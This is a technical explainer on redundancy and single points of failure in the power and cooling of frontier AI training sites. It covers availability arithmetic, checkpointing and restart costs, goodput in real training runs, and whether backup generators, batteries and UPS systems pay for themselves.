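# Redundancy and single points of failure in power and cooling for frontier AI training sites

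## How a training site is powered and cooled, and what redundancy means

A frontier AI training site is a data center, or a campus of several, where tens of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar accelerators, work together for weeks or months to produce one large AI model. The chips need a steady supply of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, which the site has to remove as fast as the chips produce it. Many data centers for cloud computing and AI now exceed 100 to 500 MW per site, and developers have proposed single campuses of 1 to 2 GW or more, according to the 2026 draft *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's power grids.

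A single point of failure is a component or supply whose loss alone stops the site or the job running there. The usual remedy is redundancy, meaning spare or duplicate equipment that takes over. Redundancy takes up floor space and costs money, so operators choose how much to install, and some AI sites have little. The choice also matters for compute governance, the steering of AI development through the chips and data centers it needs, because a government that regulates these sites could require them to have redundancy.

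Small failures matter in synchronous training because all the chips advance in step. Each chip computes its share of an update, exchanges results with the others and waits until all have finished. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta cluster of about 83,000 GPUs and notes that a power limit on even one GPU slows the whole job. A chip that stops altogether can halt the job.

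Operators protect against this with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model's training state. The software writes one at intervals, and after a failure the job resumes from the latest copy and loses only the work done since. Operators would need checkpoints even if the power never failed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) reports that Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, about one every three hours. Operators also keep spare servers, as simulated in *AIReSim* (2026), so that a job can continue while a broken machine is under repair. Because a training job can stop and resume from a saved state, as *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) stresses, it tolerates an outage far better than a payment system or a hospital database does. The size of this advantage depends on how often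 the software saves.

### From the transmission line to the rack

Electricity reaches a large site at high voltage, because the same power then needs less current and thinner conductors, and transformers lower the voltage in stages. In NERC's general layout, a main transformer lowers it from above 100 kV on the transmission system to between 13.8 and 34.5 kV, and smaller distribution transformers lower it again to about 415 V. *EasyRider* (2026) describes the power then passing through uninterruptible power supplies, distribution units and branch circuits, in that order, to the racks. The processor receives it at 0.8 to 1.2 V.

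A site with no generation of its own loses its whole power supply if its only grid connection or its only main transformer fails. Hyperscale operators, the largest cloud and internet companies, usually install one more grid transformer than the load needs, according to *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (Abudyak, Alizadeh and Sun, 2026). A spare on the site is useful partly because a new transformer takes so long to arrive. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) cites an International Energy Agency finding that average lead times for large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024.

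After the main transformers, medium-voltage switchgear (a set of breakers and conducting bars) divides the supply among the buildings. A fault here can cut power to one building, or to several if they share a section of the switchgear. The switchgear feeds distribution transformers, which supply the main switchboards inside the buildings.

Ardestani and colleagues describe a site with five buildings of about 30 MW each and four data halls per building. They treat each hall as a failure domain, meaning a group of equipment that one fault can take down together. A hall has three main switchboards rated at around 3 MW apiece, and panels rated at up to 197.5 kW feed the racks. If the site's 83,000 GPUs are spread evenly, a hall holds about 4,150 of them, or 5% of the cluster, and a main switchboard feeds about 1,400. A panel can power three or four racks of 36 GPUs, so at most about 144 GPUs.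 That is less than 0.2% of the cluster, but losing a panel can interrupt a synchronous job across the whole site until the job restarts without those racks or with spares in their place.

Switchboards and panels can also cut the power when their breakers trip on an overload. According to the Meta paper, a panel may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trips within a minute at 40%, and a main switchboard may trip within a minute at only 15%. Two boards sharing a load therefore provide redundancy only if each can carry all of it. Otherwise, when one drops out, the other trips too.

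Backup generators start too slowly to keep computers running when grid power fails. Hardware that follows the industry's voltage-tolerance curve survives a drop below 70% of normal voltage for only 20 milliseconds, while a diesel generator needs more than five seconds to start and then takes on load gradually. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a battery or flywheel system that can carry the load for seconds to minutes, supplies power until the generators take over. It also provides ride-through, which means keeping the computers running during a brief voltage or frequency disturbance. If the grid stays down, an automatic transfer switch moves the load to the generators.

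How much of a site a UPS failure affects depends on where the UPS is. NERC describes two main kinds. A central unit supports a large part of the facility, and if it breaks down, an internal bypass can connect the load straight to the grid or the generator, so the computers keep running but without protection. The other kind uses smaller battery units in the racks, which confines a fault to one rack. Abudyak and colleagues describe an intermediate design in which each pod, a subdivision of a hall, has its own transformer, diesel generator and two UPS systems. A transfer switch is a single point of failure for everything downstream of it unless a second path goes around it. Generators and batteries can also fail.

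Racks have long distributed power internally at 48 V, but at that voltage a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes. Song and colleagues identify this current, more than efficiency, as the reason for the move to 800 V direct current. Direct current also removes some conversion stages, and ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, expects in *Resilient Design* that this simpler layout can raise reliability. However, faults in direct-current systems are harder to interrupt, so these systems need more rigorous protection.

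Many AI sites lack a full set of backups. NERC notes that some data centers for AI training or high-performance computing do not need very high uptime and have no redundant backup power for much of their load.

### From the chip to the outside air

The cooling system is a second chain of equipment, and it runs on electricity from the power chain. Dense AI racks now commonly use direct-to-chip cooling, in which coolant flows through a metal cold plate on each processor. Air still cools the lower-power parts, according to *Modeling Liquid-Cooled Data Centers in EnergyPlus* (2026), so a liquid-cooled hall needs fans as well as pumps. A blocked cold plate or a leaking hose usually takes one server offline, or a whole rack if staff have to isolate it.

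Pipes called manifolds carry warm coolant from the racks to a coolant distribution unit, whose pumps and heat exchanger pass heat from the racks' liquid loop to the building's loop without mixing the two liquids. If a unit fails, every rack it serves is affected. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025) describes a research machine, far smaller than a frontier training site, in which one central unit serves every rack, so its loss would leave the whole machine without liquid cooling. The Noctua 2 cluster had a heat exchanger in each rack that connected directly to the building's loop, which limits such a fault to one rack but leaves more units to maintain. For AI data centers, ASHRAE's *Energy and Thermal Efficiency* recommends spare or duplicate pumps and heat exchangers, and two loops on each side, rack and building, so that staff can shut one for repair.

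The building loop carries the heat outdoors, and a burst main pipe or a failure of all its pumps takes down every hall that depends on it. The heat then goes into the air in one of several ways. A dry cooler blows outside air over a heat exchanger full of warm coolant, and it works as long as the air is sufficiently cooler than the coolant. *Estimating data center water use* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 5°C, so a loop that supplies coolant at 45°C can release its heat to air as warm as 40°C, which covers most climates at most times of the year. A cooling tower evaporates water, so losing the water supply can also stop the site. Chillers, which are refrigeration machines, can make the coolant colder than the outside air but use much more power.

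Operators buy more heat-rejection capacity than the load needs, both for redundancy and as a margin for the hottest weather, according to *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026). The same spare equipment serves both purposes. A dry cooler rejects less heat as the air warms, so a plant with two spare units in mild weather may have none in a heat wave.

In Meta's 150 MW cluster, each rack of GPUs stands beside two cooling racks that take heat out of the coolant and release it into the room's air, and the building has no liquid loop. A fault in one pair of cooling racks should affect only one compute rack, but the whole hall depends on its air handling. When cooling falls short, chips slow down to stay within safe temperatures before they stop, and in a synchronous job this slows the whole cluster.

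Cooling can take 10 to 20% of a site's power, according to a figure that Song and colleagues cite. NERC notes that most data centers have separate electrical distribution for cooling equipment and computers, with backup power for the cooling loads that the operator classes as critical and only grid power for some of the others. If a designer mistakenly leaves the coolant pumps without backup power, they stop in a grid outage while the UPS keeps the chips running and heating up. ASHRAE's advice therefore includes emergency heat rejection on backup power, such as dry coolers. How long the chips last without coolant flow depends on the hardware and on how much liquid the loop holds.

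### N, N+1, 2N and the Tiers

Engineers describe redundancy relative to N, the minimum equipment needed to carry the load. If a cooling loop needs four pumps, N is four. N+1 adds a fifth, so the loop can still carry the load when one pump breaks or is out for service. 2N duplicates the whole path, with two sets of four pumps, each with its own pipes, switchboard and controls. Spare units don't help when something they all share fails, such as a common pipe, so protecting against that requires a duplicate path. Designs often mix the levels. Abudyak and colleagues describe hyperscale facilities that use N+1 for the grid supply and the generators and 2N for the UPS and the distribution behind it.

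The best-known scale for whole sites comes from the Uptime Institute, a private company that has published its Tier Standard since the 1990s. The Uptime Institute (2021) explains that the standard prescribes results and leaves the means to the designer. There are four levels:

- Tier I, Basic Capacity: the site has dedicated cooling, a UPS and an engine generator. Maintenance or repair requires a shutdown of the whole site.
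- Tier II, Redundant Capacity: the site adds spare components such as UPS modules, pumps, chillers and generators. A failure in the distribution path still affects the site.
- Tier III, Concurrently Maintainable: staff can take any component or path out of service on a planned basis while the computers run.
- Tier IV, Fault Tolerant: a single equipment failure or a break in one path does not reach the computers.

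N notation doesn't fully capture the Tiers, because a site can have a spare of every machine and still miss Tier III if one pipe or cable run has no alternative. People often translate between the two anyway, and the Uptime Institute (2020) itself matched Tiers I to III with N, N+ and N+1 in a slide presentation. People also oversell Tier III. Uptime Institute's *Tier Certification* states that a Tier III site is still exposed to an equipment failure or an operator error. Abudyak and colleagues say that a Tier III design with N+1 supply and 2N distribution eliminates single points of failure, which may be true of their design but is not guaranteed by the Tier III label. Only Tier IV requires that an unplanned fault in one component not affect the computers. Even Tier I includes a generator, so a training hall without one would not meet Tier I.

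The Uptime Institute wrote the Tiers, a private standard, and has made itself the only body that certifies against them. Operators seek certification by choice or because a customer wants it. The institute counts more than 4,000 awards in over 122 countries, though one site can earn separate awards for its design, construction and operation. It reported in 2021 that builders execute more than 85% of data center designs incorrectly. The institute sells the inspections that find such errors, so the figure calls for some caution, but finished buildings can differ from their drawings, which is a reason not to judge a site by its diagram.

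The Tier Standard also contains no availability figures. The Uptime Institute removed every reference to expected annual downtime in 2009 because how staff operate a site can matter more than how well it is designed. In 2021 it attributed more than 70% of all downtime to human error. Any availability percentage that a brochure gives for a Tier therefore does not come from the current standard.

### Availability in numbers

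Availability is the share of the year in which a supply or site works. A year has 8,760 hours, and the hours lost are 8,760 × (1 − availability). People in the trade count the nines:

| Availability | Name | Time lost in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | two nines | 87.6 hours |
| 99.9% | three nines | 8.8 hours |
| 99.99% | four nines | 53 minutes |
| 99.999% | five nines | 5.3 minutes |

According to NERC, the uptime that data centers typically require ranges from the top row of the table to the bottom row. An annual percentage doesn't show how the downtime is distributed. One 8.8-hour outage in a year and 526 one-minute outages both give 99.9% uptime, but the short outages are much worse for a training run because each one sends the job back to its last checkpoint.

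Two rules give the availability of a system from that of its parts. If the parts are in series, so that the system needs all of them, the availabilities multiply:

A = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

Five steps in series between the grid and the rack, each available 99.99% of the time, have a combined availability of 0.9999⁵, or about 99.95%, which allows 4.4 hours of downtime a year. A chain like this is always less available than its weakest part. The power and cooling chains are also in series with each other, because the chips need both.

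If the parts are in parallel, so that any one of them is enough, the unavailabilities multiply:

1 − A = (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂) × … × (1 − Aₙ)

N+1 falls between the two cases. Suppose each pump in the loop that needs four works 99% of the time. With exactly four pumps, all of them work at once only 96.1% of the time, so the loop is short of a pump for about 345 hours a year. With a fifth, at least four work 99.9% of the time, and the shortfall drops to 8.6 hours. But if the five pumps share a controller that itself works 99.9% of the time, the series rule applies again and the total roughly doubles, to 17 hours.

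If a site has two grid feeds, each 99.9% available and each able to carry the whole site, the parallel rule gives a one-in-a-million chance (0.001 × 0.001) that both are down at once. That is 99.9999% availability, or about half a minute of downtime a year. This calculation assumes that the feeds fail independently, and real feeds often do not. A storm can bring down both lines, or both may come from one substation. When one event disables several supposedly independent supplies at once, it is called a common-cause failure.

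Suppose a tenth of each feed's downtime comes from events that hit both feeds. The shared part is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, and the second feed does not reduce it. The independent part is 0.0009 for each feed, so the probability that both are down independently is 0.0009², or less than one in a million. Together they give an unavailability of about 0.000101, or an availability of 99.99%. The pair is down for 53 minutes a year, about a hundred times the half minute it would be if all failures were independent.

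A third feed exposed to the same events would change almost nothing, since the 0.0001 unavailability from those events would remain. Cutting the shared portion from a tenth to a twentieth would reduce the 53 minutes to about 27. The shared portion is also the number an operator is least likely to know, because joint outages are rare. If each lasts four hours, 53 minutes a year means one every four and a half years, so a site that has run for three years may never have had one.

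## What an outage does to a training run

A broken memory chip or a failed electrical transformer can stop a synchronous training job, and much of the recovery is the same in both cases. After a power or cooling failure, however, operators must first get the building running again.

### From the stop to the first new step

While a job runs, the GPUs hold the model's current state in memory that loses its contents without power. When the job stops, the work done since the last checkpoint is lost. If the software saves a checkpoint every two hours, a failure wipes out an hour of training on average and almost two hours at worst.

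After a site outage, operators restore power by closing the breakers one section at a time, because transformers draw a surge of current when they are switched on, as do thousands of servers starting together. Coolant has to be flowing before the chips start work. The storage system, network switches and job schedulers also have to be running before the GPUs can resume training.

After an outage, some servers will not start, or will start with faults. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on 6,144 GPUs in which every server returning from repair had to pass an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours before going back into service.

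Because the job needs all its machines at once, a few missing servers can keep the rest idle. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by Lablup, which makes software for running GPU clusters, covers a training job that needed 60 of a cluster's 63 eight-GPU servers. After one hardware replacement, nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses, so servers could not rejoin and automatic restarts failed for hours. With only three spares, that job could not restart at its usual size if a power cut broke four servers. Some jobs can resume on fewer chips. Reflection AI, for example, resized its training job among five configurations during a later stage of training without losing the model's state.

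Once the hardware is ready, the software restarts the job. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, timed the steps on Meta's clusters:

1. The scheduler assigns machines. This can take five minutes if the job hands back all its GPUs and asks for a new set, and much less if a few servers are on standby.
2. The GPUs open network connections to one another, which took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000.
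3. Each process loads its part of the checkpoint. It can't start early, because, as *FFTrainer* (2025) points out, loading has to wait until the network connections are back.
4. The job runs its first step, which can take several minutes when a normal step takes about 20 seconds, because the software has to compile code and refill its queue of training data.

Loading times vary a lot between sites. In Lablup's cluster, the median load, including training data, took 31 minutes, with the storage system delivering data at only about a fifth of its rated speed. Reflection AI's job ran on twelve times as many GPUs, and its whole initialization took a median of 4.2 minutes. Its engineers had expected frequent interruptions and worked to shorten restarts beforehand, for example by having a few processes read the checkpoint and pass it to the others.

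A resumed job takes time to return to full speed. After a restart, Beam's pretraining took a median of 34 minutes to reach 90% of its normal speed and 50 minutes to reach 95%. Reflection AI estimates that a restart typically loses roughly an hour. In 19 cases, the job crashed again before it was back at full speed.

### How often to save

An operator who saves more often loses less work at each failure but spends more time saving. Let T be the interval between checkpoints, δ the time that a save holds up training, and M the mean time between failures. The share of the run lost to saving and to repeated work is then approximately

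cost ≈ δ/T + T/(2M)

The job pauses for δ once in every interval, which gives the left-hand term. A failure comes once in every M and destroys half an interval of work on average, which gives the other. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at

T = √(2 × δ × M)

The Young/Daly formula assumes that failures occur at random and that the save time and the interval between saves are both short compared with M, the mean time between failures.

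Lablup measured the formula's inputs while a 102-billion-parameter model was in training between August and December 2025. Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, so M was 56.2 hours. Saves took 18 to 32 seconds, a rough estimate based on storage traffic sampled every 30 seconds. The model trained on progressively longer pieces of text in three phases (4K, 32K and 100K tokens, or word fragments), and the saving interval changed with each phase. The time lost at the best interval in the first two rows was calculated by applying the formula to Lablup's numbers.

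| Phase | Save time | Interval used | Best interval | Cost at interval used | Cost at best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| 32K | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| 100K | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

A poor checkpoint interval adds a modest amount to the time lost. An interval twice as long as the best one increases the time spent saving and redoing work by a quarter, and one three times as long increases it by about two-thirds. In the 4K phase, which covered most of the period, the best interval would have saved 0.9% of the running time. Each failure lost an average of 0.98 hours, close to the half-interval that the formula assumes. Losses ranged from a few minutes, when staff stopped the job just after a save, to two or three hours, when it crashed late in an interval.

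The formula leaves out restart time, which doesn't depend on the checkpoint interval. In Lablup's data, the median gap before training resumed was 1.9 hours in the four cases where an automatic restart worked and 3.3 hours in the 17 where people restarted it. A gap of 3.3 hours every 56.2 hours of training adds nearly 6% to the training time, more than checkpointing added in any phase.

Bigger clusters fail more often, so they need shorter intervals between saves. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang et al., 2025) uses published figures to estimate the waste for Meta's Llama 3 405B run. Saving every 30 minutes would have wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours, about 8% of the run. Saving at the best frequency, once every 32 training steps, would still have wasted more than 300,000 GPU-hours, or 1.4%. Software that copies the model's state in the background makes δ very small, and the speed of the storage and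 network then limits how often a run can save. Reflection AI saved 7.7 TB every 250 steps this way and reports negligible slowdown.

### Goodput in real runs

Goodput, the share of a run's elapsed time spent on training steps that are kept, combines all these losses in one number. Beam's pretraining reached 77.0% goodput over 21.9 days. Reflection AI counted 103 recoveries, with a median time to the first resumed step of 9.7 minutes. Detecting the failure, shutting the job down and finding machines for it took 5.5 of those minutes.

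Those recoveries account for only a small part of the missing 23%. If each had taken the median time, together they would have used 17 hours, or about 3% of the run. Other uses of the cluster took another 1.7 days, or 8%. The remaining 12% or so must be repeated work and recoveries that took far longer than the median. Power failures probably contributed, since several of them made the whole fleet unusable. But the company also raised goodput from 73.2% to 92.3% for the last 3.4 days by relaunching with fixes that included better alerts, a different checkpoint frequency and stricter hardware checks. Luck could have affected the result over such a short period, but the gain suggests that much of the earlier loss was unrelated to the building.

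Goodput also overstates the efficiency of a run that restarts often, because it counts the slow steps after a restart as fully productive. Beam's GPUs did useful arithmetic at 21% of their theoretical peak in steady running, but at 18% averaged over all steps. Together with the goodput figure, this means the run did roughly two-thirds of the training it would have done at the steady rate without interruptions.

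Other operators report higher figures, on somewhat different definitions:

| Run | GPUs | Productive share of time |
|---|---|---|
| Beam pretraining, whole run | 6,144 | 77.0% |
| Beam pretraining, last 3.4 days | 6,144 | 92.3% |
| ByteDance, three-month job | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, fully synchronous, estimated | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, with fault-tolerant groups | about 98,000 | 80% |

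The ByteDance figure comes from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). ByteDance achieved it partly by removing suspect machines quickly and diagnosing the exact fault later. Failures with a clear error message took about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace. More than a tenth of incidents had no such message, and engineers spent over an hour and a half on one job that had frozen.

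Meta's drop to 44% productive time at 100,000 GPUs follows from a failure every 18 minutes and a restart that takes up to 10. That leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, before subtracting any repeated work. The 18-minute figure is uncertain. Salpekar and colleagues describe it as an estimate in one place and as production data in another, and their 32,000-GPU job had only 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. At that rate, with eight GPUs to a server, a 100,000-GPU job would fail about every 50 minutes, and a 10-minute restart would leave it productive 80% of the time.

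They keep training going when a GPU fails by splitting the cluster into 10 to 20 groups, each of which holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data. Only the failed GPU's group drops out, and it later copies the current state from a healthy group and rejoins. This cut the stall per failure from 10 minutes to 3.

### Why a site outage is different

If the site of Lablup's cluster also had one complete outage a year, the total failure rate would be 1/56.2 + 1/8,760 per hour, and the mean time between failures would fall from 56.2 to 55.8 hours. The best checkpoint interval in the 4K phase would shorten by a few seconds. The effect would be too small to see on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs that fails several times an hour.

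Taken alone, counts of interruptions also make power and cooling seem to matter little. Of the 678 interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues classified on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, two were due to cooling. They list no category for loss of power, though some cases may be counted under "system reboot" or "unknown".

The picture changes when the measure is hours lost. With Lablup's averages of 0.98 hours of lost work and 31 minutes of loading, and assuming that all the equipment comes back undamaged, the losses for three lengths of outage are:

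| Time without power | Lost work and reloading | Total | Share spent idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1% |
| 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 5.0 hours | 70% |
| 24 hours | 1.5 hours | 25.5 hours | 94% |

Almost all the loss from a day-long outage is idle time, which more frequent checkpoints cannot reduce. That one day would exceed the 22.6 hours of work that Lablup's cluster had to repeat after all 23 of its abnormal terminations combined.

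Many short outages can delay a training run far more than one long outage with the same total downtime. In the earlier example, both outage patterns gave 99.9% availability, but a job like Lablup's would lose about 10 hours in total to the single 8.8-hour outage and about 800 hours, or 33 days, to the 526 one-minute outages. A battery that covers one minute would prevent nearly all of the loss from the short outages and almost none of the loss from the long one.

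A site outage also defeats most of the methods that let a run recover quickly from chip failures, because they rely on other machines at the same site still running. Standby servers lose power with the rest. ByteDance's system saves at every step with less than 0.9% overhead, but it protects the backup copies against single-machine failures by spreading them within the cluster, so a power cut to the whole cluster wipes every copy held in memory. Meta's groups also recover from each other's memory. For a full restart, Salpekar and colleagues use a checkpoint that the job writes to persistent storage every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, so in a site outage that job would lose about 17 minutes of work on average, on top of the outage itself.

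An outage confined to one building could be milder. Meta keeps each group of GPUs within one building and spreads the groups over several buildings, so if one lost power, the groups in the others could in principle keep training. Salpekar and colleagues' experiments concern failures of GPUs and servers, and losing several groups at once would be harder to handle.

Outsiders seldom learn what a site outage did to a training run, because they can't see the run stop the way customers see a chatbot go down. On September 3, 2026, an outage at a Memphis compute center run by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, took the company's chatbot Grok offline for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). The company did not disclose the cause.

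### Can a site failure lose the model?

In January 2025 the Uptime Institute held a discussion among data center operators on how much resilience AI training needs. *Resiliency Requirements for AI training Deployments* (O'Neil, 2025), the notes from that discussion, warns that the failure of a whole site can destroy the model and force the company to retrain it from the beginning. For a frontier run this would mean losing weeks or months of work, which would be a strong argument for redundancy.

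The warning does not fit well with how large runs work. The participants were senior operations managers from ten organizations in finance, manufacturing, healthcare and colocation (renting out data center space), and none is described as a developer of frontier models. According to O'Neil's own notes, a checkpoint is a snapshot on disk, and frequent checkpoints avoid losses in an outage. The participants also saw no framework for choosing how often to save, although the Young/Daly formula is one.

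Disks keep their data when the power fails, so a run that saves checkpoints to disk loses only the work since its last complete one. If the power fails while the software is writing a checkpoint, that checkpoint may be unusable, and the job then needs the previous one, which operators commonly keep. Lablup's stored data grew by about 510 TB in 55 days, mostly from accumulated checkpoints of about 1.3 TB each, enough for several hundred. Going back one more checkpoint in the 4K phase would have meant losing another 2.2 hours of work. To resume properly, a job also needs a record of which data the model has already trained on, and both Meta and Reflection AI save this with the model.

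A UPS that lasts a minute or more could give a job time to write a final checkpoint before shutting down, since Lablup's saves took about half a minute. This would work only if the software got a warning and the UPS also powered the storage system and network. It would preserve at most one checkpoint interval of work, which is worth having after an hour-long outage but makes little difference after a day-long one.

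A training run loses its model outright only if every usable copy is lost. This could happen if checkpoints are kept only in memory. *Checkmate*, for instance, maintains an up-to-date copy of the model on separate CPU machines attached to the training network, and a power cut could take them down together with the GPUs. Such systems also need a slower copy on disk. Physical damage could also destroy every copy. Lablup's cluster saved to shared storage over a dedicated network, and a fire or flood that reached both the chips and the storage would be a common-cause failure for the run and its backups. Meta's "remote" storage is separate from the GPU servers but not necessarily in another building. Copying some checkpoints to a second site would protect against this, an option also discussed under training spread over several sites.

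So the roundtable's claim holds for an operator who saves checkpoints badly or keeps every copy in one place, but not for an ordinary power or cooling failure at a site that keeps several checkpoints on disk. A company training its first model might make either mistake.

A more realistic worry on the same slide is that a site below Tier III, which staff cannot maintain while it runs, could face weeks of downtime or reduced capacity when it needs a maintenance shutdown. The job can save before a planned shutdown and lose no work, but it would still finish weeks late.

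## What an outage costs and how much redundancy pays

Whether backup equipment is worth buying depends on what an idle hour costs, how many idle hours the equipment would prevent each year, and what it costs to own. Electricity is only a small part of this calculation because the chips cost far more than the power they use.

### The price of an idle hour

An hour of lost computing costs at least what the chips would have earned in rent. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses a market price of $2.40 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a GPU common in training clusters. At that price, a site with 100,000 idle GPUs loses $240,000 an hour. A full year of computing at the site is worth $2.1 billion, so every 1% of the year it stands idle costs $21 million.

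| Availability | Hours lost in a year | Rental value lost | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 876 | $210 million | |
| 99% | 87.6 | $21 million | $189 million |
| 99.9% | 8.8 | $2.1 million | $18.9 million |
| 99.99% | 0.9 | $0.2 million | $1.9 million |

Each added nine is worth a tenth of the one before, while the equipment that provides it usually gets no cheaper.

The rental price of $2.40 per GPU-hour is a floor because an operator whose own jobs are worth less would do better to rent the chips out. Newkirk and colleagues think frontier training is probably worth substantially more than that, and routine work perhaps less.

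The other method starts from the site's capital cost. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page of estimates from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts this at $31.2 billion for the Texas site as of November 2026, with 824 MW of computing load. If the owners write this off over five years, each hour costs them about $0.7 million whether the chips run or not. That is about $860 per megawatt, compared with about $2,260 by the rental method.

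Writing off the purchase price leaves out interest and running costs. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) defines the cost of an accelerator-hour more fully, as capital cost divided by lifetime, plus yearly operating cost, all divided by the hours in a year. Epoch AI's separate model of this kind, for a typical 1 GW site, gives $8.5 million per megawatt a year, or $970 per megawatt an hour. For a site of Abilene's size, that comes to $0.8 million an hour. The figure rises to $1.2 million if the servers have a useful life of three years and falls to about $0.7 million if they have one of seven. A site without power saves on electricity, but by Epoch AI's inputs that is only about 7% of the total.

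The cost method measures what the operator paid for the hour, which can be well below what the hour was worth. Rent is higher partly because it covers the provider's profit and the time when the chips are not rented.

Both methods leave out any delay to the model's release. If a new model would bring its developer an extra $10 billion a year, each day of delay postpones $27 million of revenue, nearly five times the day's rent on 100,000 GPUs. The developer never gets that revenue back if the next model will replace this one on a fixed date. If every later release also slips by a day, the developer still earns most of it a day later, unless a competitor takes the customers in the meantime. An outage in training does not always delay the release. Developers spend weeks or months refining and testing a model after the main run and can sometimes make up a few lost hours then, but a stop of several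 weeks would be much harder to make up.

### Why the number of outages matters

*A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* calculates the yearly cost of downtime as the number of failures multiplied by the loss from each. For a training job, each failure adds the 1.5 hours of lost work and reloading calculated earlier from Lablup's measurements, so the formula becomes

yearly cost = f × v × (d + 1.5)

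where f is the number of outages a year, v is the value of an hour and d is the length of each outage in hours.

In the earlier comparison of two sites with 99.9% availability, the single 8.8-hour outage would cost a site with 100,000 GPUs about $2.5 million at the rental price, while the 526 one-minute outages would cost it about $190 million. The value of a nine in the table above therefore holds only when outages are few and long.

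### What backup equipment costs

Newkirk and colleagues price diesel generators at $800 per kilowatt, a figure from a 2019 report by the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Their 100,000-GPU site needs 131 MW at peak, including cooling, so generators for the whole site would cost $105 million. Their design also includes tanks that hold enough fuel for 72 hours at full load, which would add about $3 million if the engines burn 70 gallons per megawatt-hour.

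Comparing the purchase price with a yearly loss requires converting it to a yearly payment that covers interest and repayment. Epoch AI's model does this by multiplying the cost of buildings and their equipment by 0.13. The generators then cost $13.6 million a year, the same as 57 idle hours at the rental price, so they pay for themselves if they prevent more downtime than that each year. This means that the supply without them would be available less than about 99.35% of the time.

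Newkirk and colleagues use $1,211 per kilowatt for battery cells and installation in a conventional alternating-current system. At that price, the same calculation puts a four-hour battery at $20.6 million a year, equal to the cost of 86 idle hours. The battery helps only until its charge runs out.

Prices for UPS systems and duplicate distribution are harder to find. Groww's *Everything that is built around the chips*, a newsletter from an Indian brokerage, gives shares of the total cost. Electrical systems account for 40–45% of the cost of building a data center, excluding the computers. UPS units, batteries and generators make up about 45% of the electrical cost, and transformers, switchgear and similar equipment make up the other 55%. The newsletter is a weak source for engineering costs, and its shares describe data centers in general. Assuming construction without the computers costs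 $10 million per megawatt of computing load, the backup systems cost $1.8–2.0 million per megawatt, and duplicating the rest of the electrical system would add $2.2–2.5 million per megawatt.

The table applies these prices to the 100,000-GPU site, which has 106 MW of computing load. The costs per megawatt in the first two rows refer to the site's full 131 MW.

| Equipment added | Cost per MW | Yearly cost | Idle hours it must prevent each year | Pays if availability without it is below |
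|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | $0.8 million | $13.6 million | 57 | 99.35% |
| Four-hour batteries | $1.2 million | $20.6 million | 86 | 99.0% |
| UPS, batteries and generators together | $1.8–2.0 million | $25–28 million | 104–117 | about 98.7% |
| Second distribution path | $2.2–2.5 million | $30–34 million | 127–142 | about 98.5% |

At the rental price, then, adding another nine of availability stops being worth the money somewhere between 99% and 99.9%. A site with a 99% supply loses $21 million a year to outages, enough to justify $13.6 million for generators but not the full set of backup systems. A site with a 99.9% supply loses $2.1 million a year, so even perfect generators would cost more than six times what they saved. They would be worth buying there only if the computing were worth more than about $15.50 per GPU-hour.

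Raising the value of computing from $1 to $4 per GPU-hour raises the supply availability at which generators break even only from 98.4% to 99.6%. Counting only the write-off of Abilene's capital cost puts the break-even point at 98.3%, so an operator who considers only that cost would not buy generators for a supply that is 99% available. The size of the site makes little difference, because the cost of the generators and the value of the computing both grow with it.

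These thresholds probably make backup equipment look more worthwhile than it is, because the generator price is in 2022 dollars and the calculations leave out maintenance and assume that the backup always works. However, the calculations include only lost computing, so damage from a sudden loss of cooling, for instance, would be an extra reason to buy backup for the pumps.

Generators alone start too late to keep the job running, and each restart costs $360,000 in repeated work and reloading. A UPS prevents that loss. Subtracting the cost of the generators from the newsletter's total for backup leaves $0.8–1.0 million per megawatt for the UPS and its batteries, or $11–14 million a year for the site. The UPS would have to prevent 30 to 40 restarts a year to pay for itself. This estimate is rough because it subtracts one doubtful figure from another, but a site with only a few brief disturbances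 a year would fall well short of that number.

Some UPS systems also waste power all year. A double-conversion UPS converts all the power it supplies to direct current and back, and Newkirk and colleagues assume that this loses 6% of the power. At Epoch AI's average electricity price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs the 100,000-GPU site about $4 million a year, the same as 18 idle hours would. Other designs send most of the power around the converters and waste less.

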